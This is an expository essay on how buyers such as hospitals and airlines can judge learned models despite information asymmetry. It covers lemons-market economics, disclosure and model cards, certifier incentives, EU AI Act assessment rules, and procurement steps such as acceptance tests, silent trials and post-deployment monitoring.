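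The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) gives the example of a tenant who knows more than the landowner about the growing conditions and how hard he has worked. After a poor harvest, the landowner can't tell whether the weather or the tenant was to blame. Similarly, when a developer reports that it found no new failures this year, a hospital can't tell whether the developer checked 10,000 scans or none. Evidence collected before the sale can't show how much the developer checked afterwards, so buyers need other protection, such as a contractual right to audit the developer's work.

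Buyers can usually judge a product's quality by using it, but they learn little about rare failures this way. Suppose an airline makes 2,000 approaches a year with a runway detector that misses either one runway in 10,000 or one in 100,000. After five years, the worse detector has a 37 percent chance of a clean record and the better one a 90 percent chance. If the airline initially thought the two equally likely, five clean years would make it only 71 percent sure that it had bought the better one. With 50 such customers over the same five years, the developer would expect about 50 misses from the worse detector and 5 from the better one, so it could easily tell them apart if customers reported the misses.

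Buyers may also not recognise a failure when it happens. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) points out that a hospital patient can find it hard to tell whether the staff caused a bad outcome. Similarly, a pilot who corrects a slightly crooked approach may blame the wind even if the model caused the error.

### Akerlof's market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows that trade can stop altogether when buyers cannot check quality, even if every sale would benefit both sides. Its example is used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car, but the argument also applies to learned models.

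Suppose the quality of models on the market is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A developer values a model of quality q at q, and a buyer values it at 1.5q. If buyers could see the quality, every model would sell at some price between those values, and the developer and buyer together would gain 0.5q from each sale, or 0.25 on average.

Since buyers can't see the quality, all models have to sell at the same price p. Developers offer only the models that they value at p or less. The qualities on offer therefore run from 0 to p, with an average of p/2, and a buyer can expect a model worth

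1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

Nobody will pay p for something worth 0.75p, and this is true at every price above zero, so no models are sold.

Buyers might start by offering 0.75, the average model's value to them if every model is for sale. At that price, developers withdraw the best quarter of the models. The average quality falls to 0.375, so buyers lower their offer to about 0.56, and developers withdraw more models. Each round cuts the price by another quarter.

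Under less extreme assumptions, the market collapses only partially. The Nobel background paper uses a version with only two grades of quality. Suppose a good model costs its developer 80 to supply and is worth 100 to buyers, while a bad one costs 20 and is worth 40. If a share s of the models are bad, buyers will pay up to 100 − 60s for a model of unknown quality. Developers of good models can cover their costs only if this is at least 80, which requires that no more than a third of the models be bad. If the share is higher, only bad models are sold.

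A minimum standard can restore the market. In the example with qualities from 0 to 1, if a regulator keeps out every model below one third, the rest have an average quality of two thirds. That average is worth 1 to buyers, so even the developer of the best model will sell. With a weaker minimum of 0.1, only models with a quality between 0.1 and 0.3 can be sold.

Unlike the owner of a good used car, who can keep driving it, a developer gets little from a finished model that it doesn't sell, and another copy costs almost nothing to make. The developer of a good model would therefore probably accept a low price rather than withdraw it. The damage is more likely to come earlier, when the developer decides how much to spend on quality. If thorough testing costs $2 million and doesn't change the price buyers pay, the developer loses $2 million by testing. Akerlof similarly says that the rewards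 for good quality go mainly to the whole group of sellers.

Real buyers may also be less cautious than the theory assumes. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had people do three tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews, over ten rounds. In each round, participants could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Without information about quality, they used AI too little when few systems were bad and too much when many were, and they learned little from experience. Bad systems may therefore keep their customers. The experiment involved small decisions by individuals, so it is only weak evidence about hospitals or airlines, which can pay experts to choose.

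### Why good developers may stay silent

In theory, developers of good models can solve the problem by proving how good their models are. The developer of the best model gains by doing so, because buyers would otherwise assume the model was average. Once that model is proven, the average quality of the rest is lower, so the developer of the next best model has the same reason to disclose. This process, called unraveling, continues until only the developer of the worst model stays silent, and buyers can correctly assume the worst about any model without proof. Governments would then not need to require disclosure.

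Dranove and Jin review why this often fails in practice. Proof usually costs money. In Akerlof's example, a developer gains at most 0.5q from selling a model of quality q, so it will pay 0.2 for proof only if q is at least 0.4. Lower-quality models remain unproven, so Akerlof's argument applies to them. For a runway detector, the proof might take 30,000 approaches without a miss. That test costs the same for a company with two customers as for one with two hundred, which puts small developers at a disadvantage.

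Unraveling also depends on claims that buyers can verify. Any developer can say that its detector misses fewer than one runway in 10,000. A public test with rules fixed in advance is more convincing, because a good detector is much more likely to pass than a bad one. A detector that misses one runway in 100,000 has a 74 percent chance of completing 30,000 approaches without a miss, compared with 5 percent for one that misses one in 10,000. But if developers can repeat the test in private and publish only a success, even a bad detector will eventually pass.

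A developer gains little from publishing results by subgroup if many of its customers won't read them. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, cites survey data in which 47 percent of hospitals did not assess the accuracy of their AI tools and 51 percent had no procedure for assessing bias. Another survey it cites is more favourable, with 71 percent of hospitals that had adopted AI assessing accuracy and 57 percent assessing bias.

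Fear of liability gives developers another reason not to disclose failures, since a written list could help an injured patient's lawyer show that the developer knew of the danger. Developers may then prefer not to look for failures. Compulsory disclosure can make this worse. Dranove and Jin suggest that a drug company might limit its studies of side effects if it had to publish every finding. Similarly, developers who had to publish any subgroup results they have could stop testing subgroups. Requiring them to run the tests as well as publish the results would avoid this.

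Even a developer with a better product may not want to draw attention to a danger that all such products share. Cigarette makers were reluctant to discuss long-term harm even if their own brand was less harmful. A carmaker that advertises how rarely its detector misses pedestrians at night also reminds customers that such detectors can fail.

### Model cards, datasheets and declarations

Several standard documents are meant to make disclosures easier to compare. A model card briefly summarizes what a model is for, how its developers trained and tested it, and where it works badly. A datasheet, or data card, describes where a data set came from and how people collected and labelled it. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* recommends both, along with evaluation reports and guides for putting a model into use. In a supplier's declaration of conformity,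 the supplier itself states that its product meets named requirements, much as American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The declaration commits the supplier to more than a description does, but how demanding it is depends on the requirements it names.

These documents help little if their claims are vague. Suppose a model card lists the brain-bleed program's accuracy as 98 percent. If 2 percent of scans show a bleed, a program that never reports one is also 98 percent accurate. A checkable claim would be that, on all head scans taken at five named hospitals in a stated period, version 3.2 found 380 of 400 bleeds and raised 380 false alarms on the other 19,600 scans. The developer would also state who labelled the scans. The buyer could then confirm that it has the same version, calculate the margin of error, and run a similar test on its own scans.

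The buyer still couldn't tell from the card how many versions the developer had tried, or whether some of the test scans were also in the training data. Somebody has to inspect the development records to find out. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, argues that developers should have to prove their claims, and suggests independent certification as one way to do so.

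The United States briefly required a kind of model card for some medical software. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), from January 2025 certified health-record software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 pieces of information about it. These included who paid for the tool, the data it was trained on, how well it performed and its known risks. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the requirement to a nutrition label.

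ONC, the federal office responsible for health-record software, dropped the requirement in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule it finalised on 26 October 2026. The rule takes effect around the end of the year and aims to reduce the burden on developers and health-care providers. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, puts the saving at $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, which also removes 14 certification criteria. The law firm Reed Smith reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness when it proposed the change.

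That seems a weak reason, since the requirement was only about a year old when ONC proposed to remove it, and many hospitals were not assessing their tools at all. An experiment by Erlei and colleagues provides a better reason to shorten the list. Showing participants only each system's accuracy improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. Other participants, choosing from a pool with many bad systems, saw both accuracy and training-data quality. They avoided the bad systems but handed over only 58 percent of their decisions to the systems they chose, although the good systems were right 90 percent of the time. Their results were about 20 percent worse than if they had handed over every decision.

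### What developers disclose in practice

When the FDA authorises a medical device, it publishes a summary of the evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* checked the summaries of 691 devices authorised by July 2023.

| Information | Share of summaries that give it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 53% |
| Number of cases in the study | 47% |
| Share of diseased cases found (sensitivity) | 24% |
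| Share of healthy cases correctly cleared (specificity) | 22% |
| Results of a bias assessment | 9% |
| Demographic make-up of the patients | 4.5% |

A hospital therefore couldn't learn from most summaries how many diseased patients a device missed. The FDA may know more, because public summaries can leave out information companies submitted. Some devices don't diagnose anything, so sensitivity wouldn't apply to them.

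*A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 medical AI products, which earned between 6 and 61 percent of the possible points. The documentation described the inputs and outputs of all 14 products, but it stated where the training data came from for only five and explained how people had labelled the data for only three. The four products without a scientific publication had the lowest scores. *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* applied a similar survey to three medical AI tools, which scored 59, 67 and 67 percent. Major obstacles to fuller answers included business constraints and the developers' own limited information about outside data sets they had used.

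Companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model have the same difficulty. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores the developers of such models on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data were among the areas where companies disclosed least. New questions and newly included companies may explain part of the fall. Even so, the maker of a medical chatbot often doesn't know what data the underlying model was trained on, so it can't tell a hospital.

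Published test results can also mislead even when every number is true. Erlei and colleagues note that sellers can highlight favourable benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and play down the others. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time, and its developer tests it on ten sets of 200 cases. The best of the ten scores will typically be about 93 percent by chance alone. A buyer who sees only that score will think the model makes 30 percent fewer mistakes than it does.

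Contamination, in which test cases or close copies of them get into the training data, has a similar effect because the model can repeat answers it was trained on. A model that is right on 80 percent of new cases will score 86 percent if 30 percent of the test cases are contaminated and it gets all of those right. Contamination can be accidental, since large training sets often include material from the internet, where many benchmarks are published. A buyer can't rule it out without seeing the training data, but can avoid the problem by testing the model on new cases, as outside researchers did with Epic's sepsis model.

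### Reasons to keep some information private

Developers have legitimate reasons not to publish everything. A competitor could use a detailed account of the training data and labelling rules to build a similar model without repeating the trial and error. Medical scans and dashcam videos contain personal information, and the hospitals or drivers that supplied them may have agreed to only limited uses. Publishing exactly which stickers fool a vision system would also help attackers until the developer fixes the problem.

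These reasons apply to some kinds of information much more than others. Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold training data and model parameters, but a competitor learns little from a table of detection rates by scanner model. Privacy rarely prevents a developer from publishing totals, unless a group is so small that readers could identify someone in it. A developer might reasonably keep the exact pattern of an attack secret, but an airline needs to know that its detector works badly in low sun, because its pilots will fly in those conditions even if the developer doesn't disclose the weakness. For sensitive records, the developer can let an outside tester inspect them under a duty of secrecy and publish only the findings.

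## Independent certifiers and their incentives

An independent certifier can inspect a developer's private records and issue a certificate that every buyer can use without repeating the inspection. The certificate's value depends on what the certifier examined and what it would have lost by refusing to issue it.

### From a standard to a certificate

A company that wants a certificate for its brain-bleed program relies on a chain of organisations:

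1. A standards body publishes requirements, which committees of company, government and university staff usually write.
2. An assessor compares the program or the company with those requirements by reading documents, interviewing staff or running tests. This is the conformity assessment.
3. A certifier, often the same firm, reviews the findings and issues the certificate.
4. An accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent and impartial.

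ISO, the best-known standards body, does not issue certificates itself. Accreditation is often optional, and according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, each certifier decides whether to seek it. A hospital should therefore check that its supplier's certifier is accredited for the standard in question, since experience in auditing food safety is little evidence of competence with learned models. *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification*, by the certifier DNV, explains that accreditors typically audit certifiers every year and that a certifier can lose its accreditation. But these audits usually cover the certifier's procedures and a sample of its files, so they can miss a bad certificate.

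EU law allows only one national accreditation body per country and bars it from making a profit. This makes it hard for certifiers to choose a lenient accreditor, but developers can still look for a lenient certifier.

### What each kind of certificate covers

| Certificate for | What the assessor examines | What a hospital can infer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product | One version of the program | That version met stated requirements in stated tests | Whether later versions do, and whether the tests match the hospital's patients |
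| A process | How the developer collected data, trained and tested | The developer followed the required steps | Whether the resulting program is accurate enough |
| An organisation | Policies, responsibilities and records across the company | The company has a system for handling risks and complaints | Whether this program is any good |
| A person | An engineer's knowledge, usually in an exam | The engineer knew the methods on the day of the exam | Whether anyone used them on this program |

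An organisation can get a certificate for meeting ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO describes as the first international standard for AI management systems. Such a system consists of the policies and procedures an organisation follows when it develops, supplies or uses AI. An auditor might check that the company assesses risks before each release and has someone in charge of reports of missed bleeds. The standard sets no maximum miss rate, so a company could meet it and still sell a program that misses one bleed in five. An advertisement for "ISO 42001-certified AI" would be misleading, because the certificate applies to the company.

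In July 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, added requirements for the bodies that do these audits. ISO (2025) expects it to make the audits more consistent and credible. Greater consistency should help buyers compare certificates from different auditors, but the certificates still cover only the management system.

### How certification narrows the gap

In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) explain why a certifier can learn things that a buyer can't. Some qualities, which they call credence attributes, show up only over many observations. A certifier can measure a runway detector's miss rate, for example, by pooling results from many airlines. Other qualities, which they call Potemkin attributes, can't be observed by outsiders at all. One example is how many versions the developer tried before one passed, which a certifier can find out by inspecting the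 development records.

An imperfect certificate can still help. In the earlier example, developers of good models can cover their costs only if at most a third of the models on the market are bad. Suppose 60 percent are bad and a certifier passes 90 percent of the good ones. Good certified models can then sell if the certifier wrongly passes at most 30 percent of the bad ones. If it passes only 10 percent of the bad ones, buyers will pay about 91 for a certified model that costs 80 to supply, which leaves about 11 to cover certification.

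Cihon and colleagues warn of two ways certification can fail, one of which is "symbol-substance decoupling", where the applicant gets the label without following the practice behind it. A developer might write a rule that only a separate team may see the test data, get certified, and then let the training team use the data anyway. To prevent this, they recommend that assessors return regularly, gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents, and ensure that failure has serious consequences for the applicant.

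In "means-ends decoupling", the applicant follows the required practice but the practice doesn't achieve its goal. For example, a detector that reports "no pedestrian" for every image could be certified as locally robust, because its output never changes. Criteria can also become outdated, as when a scheme requires a particular data set after a better one has appeared. Preventing this kind of failure can make it more likely that applicants don't follow the practice, because criteria closer to the goal can be harder to check. An assessor can easily confirm that a developer tested its program on 400 scans, but it is much harder to check that the program was "tested adequately", which is closer to what a hospital needs.

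Cihon and colleagues also rated the kinds of certification found in seven existing or proposed AI schemes. They judged self-certification the easiest to run. They considered it and the certification of individuals, whose knowledge soon goes out of date, the least able to ensure that the label matches the practice. They rated this match for third-party certificates of AI systems as high in their summary but medium in their text. These ratings are their own judgments, and most of the schemes had hardly begun when they wrote. Malta's voluntary scheme had opened in 2020 and had not yet received an application.

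Better evidence comes from studies of ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management. In the studies that Cihon and colleagues cite, certified companies were more likely to have good environmental practices, and companies with those practices polluted less. But well-run companies may be more likely to apply for certification, so these correlations don't show how much certification itself improved practices or reduced pollution.

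### When the developer pays

Developers usually choose and pay their own certifier. Suppose a certifier earns $200,000 a year from a developer that would move to a competing certifier if refused a certificate. Issuing a false certificate would cost the certifier $5 million if it were discovered, but the chance of discovery is 2 percent. The expected loss is $100,000, so a certifier that cared only about money would issue the certificate. At a 10 percent chance of discovery, the expected loss is $500,000 and it would refuse. Discovery is unlikely when failures are very rare, so the certifier's reputation gives buyers the least protection in these cases, which are also the hardest for them to judge for themselves.

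Even honest certifiers make mistakes, and developers can exploit this by applying to several. If each certifier has a 5 percent chance of passing a particular bad product, and their mistakes are independent, a developer that applies to five certifiers has a 23 percent chance of getting at least one certificate. To address this, European device law requires manufacturers to declare earlier refusals. Buyers could ask for the same declaration in voluntary schemes.

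The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from pollution control. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many factories to hire private auditors, who measure their pollution in three seasons each year and report to the regulator. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports. These safeguards didn't work well. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors probably reported measurements they had never taken.

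Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year randomised trial of 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
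- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant as meeting the limit, and many of those readings were just below it. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest people. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their pollution most.

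The trial tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor, and lenient auditors would still attract customers if assignment weren't random. Back-checks can deter cheating even when they cover only a fifth of the readings, because an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 11 percent chance that none is checked.

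A similar system for learned models might pay certifiers from a levy on developers and have a second laboratory repeat some of their tests on new cases. It would work best for measurements such as a detection rate. Paying assessors for accuracy would be harder when they judge a safety case, because two competent assessors can reasonably disagree about whether it is convincing. Random assignment also requires several certifiers who are competent to assess the product. The factories cleaned up partly because the regulator could fine them or cut off their electricity, whereas a developer that fails a voluntary assessment may sell its product without a certificate.

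### Breast implants and the Boeing 737 MAX

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a European CE mark, backed by the German notified body TÜV Rheinland. PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. About 300,000 women received its implants, and an English government review found that they ruptured at least twice as often as other brands.

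According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected. PIP could therefore hide the industrial silicone before each visit and show the assessors paperwork for the approved gel. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to investigate if evidence suggested that a device might not comply. EU device law now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, with tests on samples of the product.

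Central payment alone would probably not have exposed PIP, since the company deceived its assessor, but unannounced checks of the gel could have. Developers of learned models could also submit one version for assessment and sell another. A certifier can make this harder by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved version, a short code calculated from the program's files that changes if the files change. A hospital that runs the program on its own computers can check that its copy has the same code. If the program runs on the developer's servers, the hospital needs someone else to check.

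The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software, by contrast, worked as specified. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor reading indicated that the nose was too high, and it relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered it repeatedly, and the two resulting crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as only a major failure, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe therefore didn't stop Boeing from making MCAS rely on one sensor. Boeing later let MCAS move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, but key FAA staff didn't know about the change. The FAA had also delegated approval of the relevant safety assessment to Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf. A congressional committee reported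 in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic, and that Boeing had not told the FAA.

A fingerprint of a learned model's files wouldn't show that the model had been put to a new use. An aircraft maker might use a runway detector to show the pilot where the runway is, and later let the same detector steer the approach. The files would be identical, but an error could now do much more harm, so the original assessment would no longer apply. A certificate should therefore state what the model is allowed to control, and lapse if that changes.

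### Who assesses high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's requirements for medical AI also apply to other "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products and AI for certain listed uses. Who assesses a system depends on its category. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed most of the dates.

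| System | Who assesses it | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device that needs a notified body | The notified body, as part of the device assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of an electricity grid or water supply | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system, such as face recognition | The developer if it fully follows harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
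| AI safety component in machinery | Whoever machinery law requires | By 2 August 2028, through machinery law |
| AI safety component in aircraft or cars | The authorities for those vehicles | When lawmakers add them to aviation and vehicle rules |

It seems odd that a developer can assess its own safety component for a power grid, while the maker of a program that detects brain bleeds needs an outside assessor. Grid operators' engineers can demand evidence, and conventional protection can limit the damage if the component fails, but neither safeguard is guaranteed. Authorities can still investigate a false declaration and fine the developer.

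Developers can also try to avoid the high-risk category. The amendments exclude AI used only for non-safety purposes such as convenience or efficiency, which gives developers a reason to describe their products that way. But a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety, however the developer describes it.

A developer can meet the requirements by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A system that complies with these standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera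 norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced the standard's official listing on 19 October. The others were still in development.

Like ISO/IEC 42001, the new standard deals with how a company manages its work and doesn't specify how to show that a model is accurate or robust enough. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. For a high-risk system, the manufacturer can use that option only if such standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, cover all the Act's requirements for the system itself. The quality management standard alone doesn't cover them, so following it isn't enough to allow self-assessment under those laws.

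Outsiders also find it hard to see how these standards are developed. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission for more transparency about the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency matters here because the choice of a test or a pass mark can decide which products qualify.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly postpone the requirements. The delay is useful if standards and assessors are ready by the new dates, but it also extends an exemption for older products. A developer that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the requirements apply can keep selling the same design without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. A developer might therefore avoid retraining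 a model to fix a weakness, because the improved version would need an assessment that the old one doesn't.

Under one amendment, if a company turns another developer's AI system into a high-risk one, the original developer must give that company technical documents, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The developer can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

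### Delay, small firms and scarce assessors

Delaying a good product until it is certified can lead to deaths it would have prevented. Suppose an assessment takes a year, and in that year a good product would save 20 lives, while a bad one would kill 100 people before anyone withdrew it. If the assessment always tells them apart, it saves lives overall when more than one product in six is bad. If it catches only half of the bad ones, more than two in seven must be bad for it to save lives overall. The delay is a bigger problem for products that are updated regularly. If a developer retrains its model every three months and waits nine months for each assessment, its customers will always be using a version at least three releases old. Change control plans like the FDA's can avoid much of this delay.

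Small firms are again at a disadvantage, because testing costs the same however few customers they have. The EU amendments let them adapt their quality management to their size and submit simplified technical documents, which notified bodies have to accept. This reduces paperwork but not testing. A certifier could lower the cost of testing by keeping one secret test set for all applicants, as long as it limited repeat attempts and replaced the cases regularly.

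Competent assessors may be the hardest part of certification to provide. Cihon and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Europe's notified bodies lacked expertise and capacity in AI. The European Union now lets many of these bodies apply for designation under product law and the AI Act together. It also specifies which types of AI each body may assess, which should keep a specialist in conventional software from approving a neural network. But narrower designations can leave developers with fewer bodies to choose from.

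Notified bodies already designated under product law can assess high-risk AI until late January 2028 if authorities have checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the requirements for products take effect. If authorities take longer than those six months to process the applications, a developer with a good product could have nobody to assess it.

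## Procurement: tests, contract terms and monitoring

A certificate can show that a scan-reading program met its requirements in some setting, but not how well it will work with a particular hospital's patients, scanners and staff. The hospital has the most power to find out before it signs the contract, while the supplier still wants the sale. For example, a hospital might screen 10,000 women a year for breast cancer, of whom 0.6 percent have it, and want a program that flags suspicious mammograms.

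### From specification to shortlist

The hospital should first write down what the program is for, in enough detail to test. For example, it could specify that one radiologist with the program will replace two radiologists, for women aged 50 to 70, on the hospital's two scanner models, without calling back more healthy women than now. "Help radiologists find cancer" is too vague. Suppliers then have to state whether their authorised intended use covers what the hospital has specified. If a regulator authorised a program only as an aid to a radiologist who reads every scan, the supplier's evidence doesn't support letting the program clear scans alone. Asking suppliers about this takes little effort and may rule out several products.

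The hospital can then ask the remaining suppliers for results by site and subgroup. A program that finds 90 percent of cancers across five equally large test sites may find 95 percent at four of them and 70 percent at the fifth. If the fifth is the only one with the buyer's scanner model, the average is misleading. The hospital should also ask how many cancers each figure is based on. A program that finds 28 of 30 cancers has a measured rate of 93 percent, but its true rate could be anywhere from 78 to 99 percent.

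### The acceptance test

The hospital can check these claims with a sealed test. It chooses stored scans that the supplier has never seen, keeps the answers secret, and sets the pass mark in advance. The program runs on the hospital's own computers so that the supplier can't keep the scans. If the program fails and the supplier adjusts it, the hospital needs new scans for the next attempt.

If the program finds 180 of 200 cancers, its observed sensitivity is 90 percent. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200), or 2.1 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent margin of error of about 4 points either way. If 0.6 percent of screened women have cancer, the hospital needs the records of about 33,000 women to get 200 cases, which is more than three years of screening.

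| Cancers in the test | Margin around 90 percent | Women screened to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 points | 8,300 |
| 200 | 4 points | 33,000 |
| 860 | 2 points | 143,000 |
| 3,460 | 1 point | 577,000 |

The margin of error is wider for subgroups. If 40 of the 200 cancers are in women with very dense breasts, the margin for that group is about 9 percentage points.

The hospital can test the program on scans from the 200 women with cancer and a random sample of 1,000 healthy women, rather than all 33,000 women, as long as it doesn't judge the program by the share of flags that are correct. If the program flags 180 of the cancers and 5 percent of the healthy women, 78 percent of its 230 flags in this test will be correct. In ordinary screening, where cancer is much rarer, only about one flag in ten will be correct.

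The choice of cancers also matters. Cancers that radiologists found at screening are the easiest to collect, but in the Swedish trial's control group, about a quarter of all cancers appeared between screenings. A program that finds 95 percent of the cancers radiologists caught and 40 percent of those they missed has an overall sensitivity of about 81 percent, but a test using only the cancers they caught would give a figure of 95 percent. To include the missed cancers, the hospital has to use scans old enough for those cancers to have been diagnosed since, and the scans may come from scanners it has replaced.

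A higher pass mark rejects more weak programs but also more good ones. If the mark is 180 of the 200 cancers, a program with a true sensitivity of 85 percent passes about 3 percent of the time, but one with a true sensitivity of 90 percent fails 44 percent of the time. If the mark is lowered to 174, the better program passes 93 percent of the time, but the worse one passes 25 percent of the time. Only a larger test reduces both kinds of mistake.

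### Sharing the cost of tests

Twenty such hospitals together see about 1,200 cancers a year, so they could collect 200 new cases in two months. If each hospital ran its own 200-case test, experts would have to confirm 4,000 cases. One shared test, plus a local check of 30 cancers at each hospital, would reduce that to 800.

The local check is needed because an average across hospitals can hide one where the program works badly. Thirty cancers are enough to reveal a serious problem. A hospital that rejects the program for missing eight or more of them would catch a fall in sensitivity to 60 percent about 96 times in 100, and would wrongly reject a program with 90 percent sensitivity less than once in 100. But it would catch a fall to 80 percent only about a quarter of the time.

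In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024) proposed a version of shared testing in which laboratories would test products on data from many health systems, so that a small hospital would not have to build its own test. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group that includes hospitals and technology companies, took up the idea. Critics objected that large members could end up judging their smaller competitors, and in 2025 senior US health officials publicly distanced themselves from the coalition. There is little published evidence yet on whether such laboratories change what hospitals buy.

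Shared registries, which collect results after purchase, have a better record for other medical products. From 2007 Australia's national joint replacement registry reported that patients with one model of metal hip needed repeat surgery unusually often. No single surgeon would have had enough patients to be sure of this. The maker withdrew the hip in Australia in 2009 and worldwide in 2010. The American College of Radiology has started a registry for imaging AI, Assess-AI, which compares programs' outputs with radiologists' reports. This comparison can reveal a hospital where the two disagree unusually often, but not the cancers that both miss.

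### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the program analyses new patients' scans as they arrive, but the doctors treating those patients don't see its output. *Surfacing best practices for AI software development and integration in healthcare*, a 2023 editorial, reports a growing consensus that hospitals should run one before using a program clinically.

*The silent trial* shows how much a test on stored data can miss. A team built a model to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had a blocked one. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, on new patients. The team found that the infants' ages, the image format and the proportion of blocked kidneys on each side had changed. After corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of new patients. Without the silent trial, doctors might have discovered the problem through its effects on infants.

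A silent trial also tests the connections around the model. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside patient records, notes that the trial can reveal broken data feeds and badly chosen test patients. For example, developers may have left out patients based on information that becomes available only after the model has to make its prediction. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* also lists delays, missing data and types of patients the model doesn't support as things to check.

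A year-long silent trial of the mammogram program would include about 60 cancers, enough to measure sensitivity to within 8 percentage points. It would measure the false alarm rate to within half a point. The hospital also has to decide what to do when the program flags a cancer that the radiologists missed, because keeping the output secret could harm the patient. A radiologist who isn't involved in the routine readings could review the highest-scoring scans every week. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on clinical AI in use, reports that silent trials vary widely and lack formal guidance.

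### Rollout, monitoring and retirement

A silent trial can't show how radiologists will react to the program. To find out, the hospital can start using it at one clinic while two radiologists still read every scan, and remove the second reading only if the results remain good. It can also choose at random which days the program is on, so that it can fairly compare results with and without the program.

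Where a program shows an alert only above a certain risk score, hospitals can estimate the alert's effect by comparing patients who score just above the threshold with those who score just below it. The two groups are much alike, except that doctors see an alert only for the higher-scoring group. The estimate applies only to patients near the threshold.

After rollout, the hospital can most easily monitor how many scans the program flags. In the example it should flag about 46 a month, though the number will usually vary by chance between 33 and 59. If new scanner software doubles the false alarms, the hospital will notice within a month. But the program flags only four or five real cancers a month, so even if its sensitivity fell to 50 percent, the monthly total would drop by only about two, which is well within the chance variation.

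To notice a fall in the program's sensitivity, the hospital has to count the cancers the program misses. At 90 percent sensitivity it should miss about 6 a year, and at 80 percent about 12. If the hospital investigates whenever it counts 12 or more, it will rarely investigate while sensitivity is still 90 percent, but it has only about an even chance of noticing a fall to 80 percent in any one year. The count also comes late, because some missed cancers take up to two years to appear. Twenty hospitals pooling their counts would have more cancers to judge by in one month than a single hospital has in a year.

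Rerunning a fixed set of stored scans after each update is quicker and would show whether the new version is worse on those scans. It can't reveal a change in the patients or the scanners, so the hospital needs to do both.

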